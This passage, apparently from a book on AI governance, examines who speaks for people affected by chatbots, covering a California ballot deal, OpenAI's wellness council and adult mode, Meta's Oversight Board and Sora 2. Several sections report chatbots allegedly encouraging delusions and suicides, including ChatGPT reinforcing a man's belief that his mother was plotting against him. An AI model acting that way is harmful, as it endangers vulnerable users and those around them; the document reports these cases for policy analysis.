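In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an advocacy organisation that rates media for families, negotiated with OpenAI over AI rules for children. It had sponsored a California bill on companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on tech industry lobbying in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, thanked the governor, according to Tech Policy Press's *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

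Common Sense Media then planned to take its rules directly to California's voters. OpenAI proposed a competing measure that largely reflected existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. On 9 January the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Its terms, as Common Sense Media (2026) announced them, would have required companies to

- work out which users are children and give them protective settings;
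- stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children or simulating romance with them;
- offer parental controls, with alerts when a child shows signs of self-harm;
- stop advertising aimed at children, and get parents' consent before selling or sharing children's data;
- assess risks every year and undergo independent safety audits.

California's attorney general would have enforced the joint ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media. Common Sense Media's original version would also have let parents and children sue AI companies, but the joint version dropped this, according to MEXC. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) also describes the switch to enforcement by the attorney general. Under the joint version, a bereaved family would have had to rely on the attorney general to act.

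Two other groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, objected to the measure in a letter to lawmakers. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that they complained the measure protected children only from narrowly defined "severe harms", which left out emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. They also thought it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer laws. John Bennett of CITED said the first warning sign was that Common Sense Media and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been lobbying alongside them. He also pointed out that changing the measure after voters approved it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

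More than two dozen organisations later asked OpenAI to withdraw from the ballot and dissolve its campaign committee while lawmakers worked on a bill, Decrypt reported. They too objected to the limits on families' claims.

Steyer defended the merged measure on practical grounds, saying that competing measures would confuse voters and that this one was the strongest of its kind in the country. Any trustee could reasonably argue that, because OpenAI could afford an expensive campaign, a certain gain for children may be worth more than a better law that loses. But families were giving up the right to sue, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they had agreed to this.

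The agreement meets the four tests unevenly. Common Sense Media was not itself exposed, though children and their families were. Authorisation was weak, since the millions of parents who use its film and app ratings haven't appointed it to bargain for them. Accountability was better than in most private deals because voters would have had the final say on the measure, but children can't vote, and adults could only accept or reject the whole package.

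The most disputed question is whether the representative is independent of the company. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the campaign committee's only funder and had pledged $10 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted the credibility Common Sense Media would bring. But Common Sense Media says it wrote the measure itself. It had fought OpenAI's lobbyists a few months earlier, and its institute later published critical tests of ChatGPT's teen mode. It evidently could still oppose the company, but that doesn't show it bargained as hard as it could have in January.

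Common Sense Media had said from the start that it would accept either route, and the rules eventually came from the legislature. Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, held his photograph at an event for the new laws that day, as *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (Education Week, 2026) shows. It is unclear from her attendance how much families influenced the text of the law.

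Adam's Law gives harmed children a limited right to sue. Common Sense Media had given up on such a right in January, but OpenAI was willing to accept one by September. Common Sense Media may have conceded too much, but the ballot campaign may also have pushed lawmakers to act, and OpenAI faced many more lawsuits in September than in January.

### When convenient intermediaries replace the affected

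Common Sense Media's role was at least public. A substitution is harder to notice when an official record calls the substitutes "the community". Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, found such a substitution in the records of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child-welfare department has used a screening tool since August 2016. The tool scores a family's risk when someone phones the county to report suspected abuse or neglect.

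The county's FAQ describes community engagement as a priority and reports six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena found these stakeholders identified in a separate evaluation as the department's own staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. In the official documents they examined, families appeared only as people whose data the tool used, never as participants.

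Pandey and Saxena call this "proxy substitution". They read 22 documents from Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland and coded whose voice appeared, how the text described people's contributions, how it justified decisions, where in the document the community appeared, and what it left out of the community's own statements. Both coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion.

The substitution seems to have affected which questions the county considered. In the meetings, presenters assured people that the tool would use only data the county already held. Separate research with affected families had recorded a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that answered this objection. The county's ethical review concentrated on accuracy and concluded that there were serious ethical problems with *not* using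 the most accurate tool available. Service providers may well have been better placed than parents to discuss data, but they were less likely to ask whether the county should score poor families at all.

Yet intermediaries can protect people in ways that meeting records don't show. An independent analysis that Pandey and Saxena cite found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases selected for investigation. Once the tool was running, caseworkers reduced the gap to 9% by using their own judgement, though they had been poor substitutes for families in deciding whether to build it.

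The study shows that families are absent from the official documents, but not that no parent attended a meeting. An advocacy group in the meetings may have included parents whose children had been taken away. If so, the county left out the fact that would have best supported its claim to have engaged the community.

Letting affected people speak doesn't ensure that they influence the decision. In Detroit, residents spoke against police facial recognition at public hearings, and the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents. The council extended the contract anyway. Oakland has a stronger arrangement, in which the council must consider a recommendation from an independent privacy commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before approving surveillance technology. But the nine commissioners were volunteers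 with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commissioners had requested. Pandey and Saxena conclude that affected people need authority outside the institution before any consultation begins. Three American cases can't establish that as a general rule, but they do show why independence should be assessed separately.

Fernway can check its own papers for substitution by replacing "stakeholders" or "the community" in each launch memo with the names of the people and organisations consulted. "We consulted the community about image abuse" might then become "we spoke to two trust-and-safety consultants and a payments company".

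### A group that disagrees: the retirement of GPT-4o

Even a speaker who passes all four tests can't represent a group whose members want opposite things. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day.

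The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users that month, and 0.1% of them is 900,000 people, though the number on any single day would be lower. Free users couldn't select the model, so the share among users who could must have been higher.

In *“Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human”* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied the first protest using 1,482 posts by 381 accounts on X over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that complained about losing the choice were more likely to mention users' rights. Lai concludes that how a company changes a companion product can matter as much as the change itself.

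Before GPT-4o's final retirement, independent researcher Ursie Hart surveyed 280 of its users. The Guardian reported that 95% of them used it for companionship, and that 64% expected its removal to significantly or severely affect their mental health.

Both studies drew on people who were upset enough to post or answer a survey, so neither shows how many GPT-4o users felt the same way. They also can't show whether the model was good for the people who loved it, since someone whose delusions it had encouraged might have been among its most loyal defenders.

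Other people wanted the model retired. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven California lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, told the BBC he hoped the retirement would reduce the harm he had seen. He also expected some grieving users to come to his group for help.

Non-users also had a stake, and a survey of GPT-4o's users would have left them out. One was Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had strengthened his belief that she was conspiring against him.

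Under the four tests, attached users and injured people both pass on exposure, and both could criticise OpenAI freely. Neither group had chosen a representative for all its members. Allotting committee seats by group size would heavily favour the attached users. If 0.07% of 900,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI had estimated for all its users, that would be 630 people, too few for a single seat. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, neither group size nor the number of angry posts would settle the matter. Hart's 64% is more relevant because it concerns harm to people's lives, but it is a prediction, and checking it would require following the same people after February.

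If Fernway ever has to retire Wren, the company should give each side its own speaker and report the disagreement to whoever decides. An average of the two positions, such as keeping Wren for half as long, might satisfy nobody. Deciding whether to retire Wren separately from how to do it would also help. The two sides may never agree on whether Wren should continue, but they could well agree that users need more than two weeks' notice, a copy of their conversations, and somebody to call on the day Wren closes.

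## Ways of consulting, and whether they changed the product

Once Fernway has chosen people to speak for the former girlfriend and the neighbour, it has to consult them while their answers can still change Wren. Few companies seem to do this. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. In the survey, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. For affected non-users, the figures were 32% and 11%.

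These are shares of all 130 respondents. Of the 37 who said their system affected the public, three (8%) had involved the public. Of the 42 who said it affected non-users, six (14%) had involved them. Another eight respondents had involved "affected non-users" without listing them as affected, so some people may have misread a question. Kallina and colleagues conclude that companies are no more likely to involve a group when their system affects it. Their tests found no significant difference, but with numbers this small they could easily have missed one. The low overall shares are more reliable than this comparison.

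Companies most often involve typical users (58%), followed by outside subject experts (23%). Forty-four percent of respondents said the developers usually decide whom to involve, while 35% named senior executives, 35% the legal team, and only 14% an ethics owner.

Most of this contact also comes late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which can start only when there is something to test. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said their own management, or a customer's, had set it. In a prototype or usability test, the former girlfriend could comment on where to put Wren's "report" button, but the photo upload would already exist.

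The motives for consulting outsiders are mostly commercial. In the 56 guidance documents that Kallina and colleagues reviewed, 26 of 29 organisations recommended involving outsiders to shift power over decisions. Only 11% of the practitioners gave that kind of reason, compared with 48% who wanted a more usable product. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said that management cared only about the company's reputation. Regulation seems to make a difference. In regulated industries, 17% of respondents had brought in an outside risk assessor, compared with 2% elsewhere, but those respondents were no more likely to involve the public.

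The sample has limits. Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 84% lived in Europe. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it, and ordinary practice may be worse. But only 30% of the systems were for the general public. Many of the rest were tools for an organisation's own staff, which may give developers less reason to consult outsiders. Consultation on companion chatbots could therefore be better or worse than in this sample.

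### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban renewal programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. She had seen officials call very different things participation, and she ranked them by how much power each gave citizens. The examples here apply her eight rungs to Fernway.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it might look like at Fernway |
|---|---|---|
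| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Affected people run the product |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A victims' group has the final say on the photo upload |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Fernway and the group must agree on the photo rules |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | The group has seats on a committee that Fernway can overrule |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Fernway runs a survey, then decides |
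| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Fernway publishes the photo rules |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Fernway offers upset users a webinar on managing their feelings |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | A parent joins a committee so that Fernway can mention it in adverts |

The IAP2's spectrum is similar to Arnstein's ladder, but it has no level for exercises that only look like participation. Arnstein argued that asking people for their views changes little unless they can make the organisation act on them.

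A higher rung isn't always better. The neighbour wants to be left alone, not to help run a chatbot company. If subscribers controlled Wren, they could vote for features that harm people outside the group. Arnstein also acknowledged that the ladder simplifies, since neither officials nor citizens are a single bloc. And a body can have a lot of power over something small, so it helps to ask what it has power over as well as how high it sits on the ladder.

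### Surveys about how a model should behave

Consultation, the fourth rung, can reach many people cheaply. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The sample was meant to be representative by age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

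Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, so the average person voted on only a few dozen. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unworkable. Polis then sorted participants into groups by how they had voted, and found two. To pick statements with support in both, the organisers used a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

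consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77. One with 95% and 30% scores 0.29, even though most people support it if the groups are similar in size. This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it also removes statements the groups disagree about. For example, the statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities failed because the groups didn't agree on it.

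The score protects only groups large enough for Polis to detect. In a sample of 1,000, one or two people would be likely to show signs of suicidal planning, and Polis would count their votes as part of one of the two main groups.

About half of the public's principles matched ideas in Anthropic's constitution. The rest focused more on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each set of principles. The two models performed about equally well on language and maths, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

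This was a research model, so the experiment didn't directly change what customers used. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it made a small, traceable change to its product by adding a principle from the public's version that encouraged respect for disability rights. Anthropic kept control of every other decision, including whether to repeat the exercise. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

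For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to prompts on contested subjects and explain their rankings. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted some, largely to clarify existing principles.

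OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests. Participants tended to want the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also tended to want it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said matched its intended direction but needed more research.

OpenAI had been considering allowing sexual content for more than a year. In May 2024, the first draft of its Model Spec said the company was exploring sexual and other explicit content "in age-appropriate contexts" (Michigan Public, 2024). Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, wanted people to discuss whether OpenAI's products should ever produce erotica or nudity, though she ruled out deepfakes. If OpenAI had launched erotica right after the survey, the launch would not have shown whether participants had influenced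 the company, because the two already agreed. OpenAI's refusal of the request about political content is better evidence of who made the decisions.

### Forums that give people time to think

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is designed to measure what people would think about a subject after hearing more about it, whereas an ordinary survey records what they think beforehand. Organisers recruit a representative sample, survey it, and send everyone balanced briefing material. Participants then discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey again.

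Meta ran such a forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023, asking 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. Most participants thought chatbots could be human-like, and could use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users were informed.

That result describes Wren rather well, so Fernway's product team would probably like to quote it. But the condition about informing users doesn't address every harm, since the man who thinks his neighbour is plotting may already know that Wren is software. The participants also gave a general view about chatbots, which most people use without serious harm, so the result doesn't establish what Wren should do for those at higher risk.

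It is also hard to find anything the forum changed. Meta had launched 28 AI characters the month before, some of them played by celebrities, so it had already decided that chatbots could be human-like when the participants endorsed the idea.

In November 2025, the same Stanford lab held a forum on AI agents for a group of companies that included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. About 500 people from the United States and India took part. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medical and financial ones, where they wanted safeguards such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. This finding is more useful to a designer, because a company can choose whether to build an approval step. Involving several companies also makes it harder for one of them to shape the agenda around its next launch. But the companies had promised only to consider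 the results, so the forum remains on the fourth rung.

### OpenAI's expert council and sexual conversations

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of eight experts on psychology, psychiatry and how people interact with computers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI, and states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." This is placation, the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, where advisers have seats but the company can overrule them.

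The members of OpenAI's wellness council were professionals, such as a paediatrician who had run a health foundation and a researcher on digital treatments for depression. OpenAI had recently been sued over Adam Raine's suicide, but Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*, noted that the council had no suicide prevention expert. The announcement also didn't mention any bereaved parents or people who had been through a crisis while using ChatGPT. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only six members, with no explanation for the drop.

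The advice seems to have had some effect on how features work. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked several of its future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. According to OpenAI, their answers shaped the tone of the alerts. The council also advised on a feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. It works like this:

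1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that includes no part of the conversation.

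More than 260 doctors and the American Psychological Association also contributed, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which parts came from the council. The feature works only if the user has already chosen a contact, and it sends alerts only about self-harm. If a user became frightened of his neighbour, the feature would alert neither the contact nor the neighbour.

The council's influence faced a harder test when Sam Altman announced on X, within hours of the council's introduction, that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he hadn't told his staff beforehand. He argued, reasonably, that adults can watch films that children can't, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". Adults who want such conversations also have a stake in the decision, and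 a committee of psychologists isn't an obvious body to decide what they may read.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for an "adult mode". All the members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to the mode. OpenAI's age estimates were wrong often enough to make the second warning plausible. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

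The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead anyway. The members were therefore responding to a decision and had no power to delay it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* mentions some safeguards OpenAI offered, including training the model to discourage exclusive emotional dependence, encouraging users to keep up their real relationships, and studying the long-term effects. The launch would also be limited to text.

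In early March, OpenAI postponed the feature. A spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had higher priorities, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and proactive, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. The Journal reported the council's objections later that month. By 25 March, OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it would first study how sexual conversations and emotional attachment to a chatbot affect people, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

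It would be easy to conclude that the council won. But The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures:

- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out.
- Some staff doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission.
- At least eight lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.
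- Some investors thought the feature risked the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside".

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The council's unanimous opposition hadn't been enough by itself, since OpenAI was still planning to launch the feature nearly two months later. The council may still have influenced the outcome indirectly. Its first warning was about emotional attachment, which OpenAI now says it must research before deciding. The council's objection also became harder to ignore once a newspaper had printed it. But the public learned of it from a leak, because OpenAI had published neither the advice nor a reply.

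The feature had not returned by September 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper *Crítica*, reports that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied. OpenAI has postponed the decision and could still launch the feature.

OpenAI's relations with the council seem to have survived. In February, between the dispute and the hold, OpenAI was still crediting the council's work on the trusted contact feature, and one member, Munmun De Choudhury, publicly welcomed the feature in May. Experts have also advised on tests of the model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's answers to distressed users and reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its own standard. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test written with more than 80 licensed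 experts. This test is open, so other people can run it and disagree with the results.

### Meta's Oversight Board

An outside body has more power if the company has agreed in advance to obey it. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about posts, and the Board began taking cases in October 2020. Meta funds the Board through a trust that the company can't simply empty if it dislikes a ruling. The Board chooses its cases from user appeals and referrals by Meta. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days.

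In Arnstein's terms, the Board has delegated power over individual posts but only an advisory role on the rules. In a 2024 case, an Instagram account had posted an AI-made nude image of an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but Meta automatically closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it. Meta closed the user's appeal the same way. It removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

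In a similar US case, Meta had removed the image quickly because it already had a copy in a database of banned pictures. Meta said it hadn't added the Indian woman's image to the database because, unlike the American image, it had not appeared in news reports. The Board objected that many victims of sexual deepfakes are not in the public eye and would have to find and report each copy themselves. It also recommended rewriting Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" so that it was clearly about consent and covered newer tools.

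The former girlfriend is the kind of person the Board was worried about, but it considered her situation without hearing from her. The Board could consider the case because one user persisted through two automatic refusals. Most people would probably have given up, and the Board takes up only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives.

The Board's recommendations can also change rules for everyone. In February 2024, it criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media in a case about an altered video of Joe Biden. The policy covered AI-made videos that showed people saying things they hadn't said, but not videos that showed them doing things they hadn't done. Two months later, Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made content, and credited the Board's feedback.

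Meta has made the larger decisions itself. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised it for acting hastily and publishing no assessment of the effects on human rights. The Board's cases also begin with a post, after the harm has happened. When Meta's staff approved rules that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, there was no post that anyone could appeal to the Board.

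Fernway could cheaply copy the best part of this arrangement by letting an outside reviewer make binding decisions on complaints from people in Wren's images, and by promising to reply publicly when the reviewer recommends changing the model. The reviewer would need to receive complaints from people without an account, or the former girlfriend couldn't use the process.

### Bargaining over Sora 2

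Performers and film studios got faster results from OpenAI without sitting on a council. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. Users could put a living person's likeness in a video only if that person had opted in, but they could use copyrighted characters unless the studio had told OpenAI to keep them out. Users were soon making videos of well-known cartoon characters.

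The changes came within three weeks:

| Date | Who objected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Studios and other rights holders | Promised them more control over their characters, closer to an opt-in, and a share of revenue |
| 16 October | The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. | Paused videos of King after users had made disrespectful ones, and let representatives of other public figures opt out |
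| 20 October | The actor Bryan Cranston, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies | Expressed regret, and strengthened its safeguards against copying people's voices and likenesses without consent |

Cranston had found his likeness in Sora videos although he had never opted in. He took the problem to SAG-AFTRA, which led to a joint statement by him, OpenAI, the union and the agencies. This was closer to partnership than anything OpenAI's council had, because the two sides negotiated the text and the union could have refused to sign it. But OpenAI kept control of the model, its training data and the technical details of the safeguards, so the union had to rely on complaints to find out whether the safeguards worked.

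In November, the consumer group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 because of the danger of deepfakes, but OpenAI kept it running and did not announce the app's closure until March 2026. The Next Web attributes that decision to Sora's heavy use of computing power relative to its revenue, and to a wider retreat from consumer experiments.

The economist Mancur Olson offered part of the explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. A handful of studios own most of the famous characters, and they already had a trade association. The women who might be put in a sexual video also have a lot at stake, but they don't know one another and mostly don't know in advance that they will be victims.

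Organisation isn't enough by itself. In May 2023, more than 150 content moderators and data workers in Nairobi, including some who had worked on ChatGPT, voted to form a union. They had a strong complaint and a large common interest, but technology companies could send the work to another contractor or another country. The Hollywood groups had leverage that the Nairobi workers lacked:

- Like the authors who sued Anthropic, they could claim large sums without proving a loss. At the maximum of $150,000 a work, a studio with 200 registered films could threaten a claim of up to $30 million.
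- They had something OpenAI wanted. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion. The deal collapsed when OpenAI closed the app, before any money had changed hands, but in October the hope of such deals gave OpenAI a reason to be accommodating.
- They could speak with one voice. OpenAI could settle the dispute over performers' likenesses with a few organisations, whereas an agreement with one victim of a deepfake would leave thousands of others free to object.
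- Their complaint was easy to demonstrate. Anyone could watch a video and recognise Cranston, while a family has to prove what a chatbot did to somebody's mind.

Bargaining can help people who take no part in it. A filter that blocks copies of a person's face made without their consent can protect a teacher as well as an actor, and the joint statement extended the principle of consent to individuals generally. But this benefit depends on other people's interests matching the negotiators'. A studio has no particular reason to ask that a schoolgirl have a better way to report a video, and a filter for famous faces would satisfy many celebrities without protecting her.

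Fernway can't give the former girlfriend a trade association, but a regulator or legislature can give people like her some of the leverage that a trade association provides, for example by setting a minimum award for each non-consensual image or letting victims' groups sue on their behalf. Without such measures, how quickly a company responds will depend partly on how well the injured people can threaten it, which has little to do with how badly they are hurt.

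### A checklist for telling influence from display

Six questions help to separate a consultation that can change a product from one that mainly decorates the launch.

1. **When did the company ask?** The best time is before it has chosen the feature, when dropping it costs little. By the time there is a prototype, engineers have spent months on it and somebody has probably promised a launch date.

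2. **Was the question still open?** OpenAI had told its council that erotica would go ahead, so the members' advice on whether to launch it came too late. Fernway can test itself by writing down what it plans to do before it consults anyone, then comparing this with what it does afterwards. If the two are identical after every consultation, the people consulted either agree with Fernway remarkably often or have no influence. Without that earlier record, a company can credit the public with a decision it had already made.

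3. **Did it publish its reasons for refusing?** OpenAI did this after its public survey, and Meta has to do it for the Oversight Board's recommendations. A published reason gives outsiders something to check. If Fernway rejects a safeguard because it would annoy too many subscribers, a journalist can ask how many. Some advice has to stay private, such as a victim's account of what happened to her, but the company can still publish the recommendation and its answer.

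4. **Could anyone delay the launch?** A delay is a weaker power than a veto, and a company may find it easier to accept. Suppose the organisation for victims of image abuse can hold up Wren once, for 60 days. On Fernway's earlier figures, subscribers would lose about $3.3 million of benefit, and the women would be spared about $0.8 million of harm. The net cost is $2.5 million. If Fernway uses the time to build a safeguard that halves the harm, the delay pays for itself in about a year, ignoring the price of the safeguard. The power could also be misused, which is a good reason to limit it to one delay and require written grounds.

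5. **Who paid the people consulted, and how?** Unpaid consultation selects people who can afford to take part, but payment can make an adviser reluctant to object, which bears on the test of independence. Fernway could pay a fixed fee in advance through a third party, and promise that criticism won't affect it. If the fee is public, readers can judge for themselves whether it is large enough to matter.

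6. **Did someone check later?** A promise to add a safeguard is easy to make and may not survive contact with real users. OpenAI had consulted experts on its alerts to parents, but the outside tests of its teen mode in October 2026 raised doubts about whether parents would receive them in time. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, brought those results to a wider public within weeks of the launch. Fernway shouldn't leave this to chance. It could pay the victims' organisation to come back three months after Wren's launch, upload photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, and try to get sexual images of them.

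## Weighing a safeguard that protects one group and burdens another

Suppose Wren passes that test because Fernway has trained it to refuse every request to alter a photo of a person. A widow who used Wren to restore pictures of her husband can no longer do so. She did nothing wrong, and the refusal doesn't protect her. Safeguards burden people too, and those people are often not the ones being protected.

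### Age checks

OpenAI uses a model to estimate ChatGPT users' ages, and its stated policy is to apply the under-18 version when the model isn't confident. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model based on how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use it over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. The first burden is therefore a loss of privacy for adults generally, including those whose age the model gets right.

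Adults whom the model misclassifies as teenagers can verify their age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults stuck in the teen version still thought proving their age would invade their privacy. Adults who don't want OpenAI to estimate their age can opt out only by showing Persona their face or ID.

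An age check places little burden on people without documents where a selfie is enough. In Italy, however, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID, and the ID must be valid and show a full name, date of birth and clear photo. An adult migrant without papers could then be unable to leave the teen version.

### Alerts to parents

When software flags a ChatGPT conversation, trained staff review it and may notify the parents by email, text or push notification, according to *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025). Sewell Setzer's parents might have wanted such an alert.

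But alerting parents helps only if the child is safe at home. Schools that monitor pupils' online activity offer some evidence of the risks. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, 13% of students reported that monitoring had revealed their own or an acquaintance's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent. The share who were outed themselves may be far lower, since a whole class can know of the same case. CDT also found that 47% of LGBTQ+ students thought it appropriate to tell parents about a possible mental health crisis, compared with 63% of other students.

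ChatGPT's alerts reveal less than school monitoring can. Parents learn the type of danger, such as self-harm, but can't read the conversations. Still, a parent who learns that a son may be suicidal will ask him why, and if he is gay and hasn't come out, he may not be able to answer safely.

Teenagers can refuse to link their account to a parent's, or unlink it at any time. This protects some teenagers who are at risk at home, though a controlling parent may insist on the link. But it also lets a teenager in crisis avoid an alert that would have helped. Common Sense Media thinks parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

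### Referrals to the police

In early 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police.

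OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today.

Referrals to law enforcement can protect people who have never used the product. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, which checked that the woman was safe and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. He had been harassing her by phone, but he had told ChatGPT that she didn't know about these threats, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), so she couldn't have protected herself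 against them.

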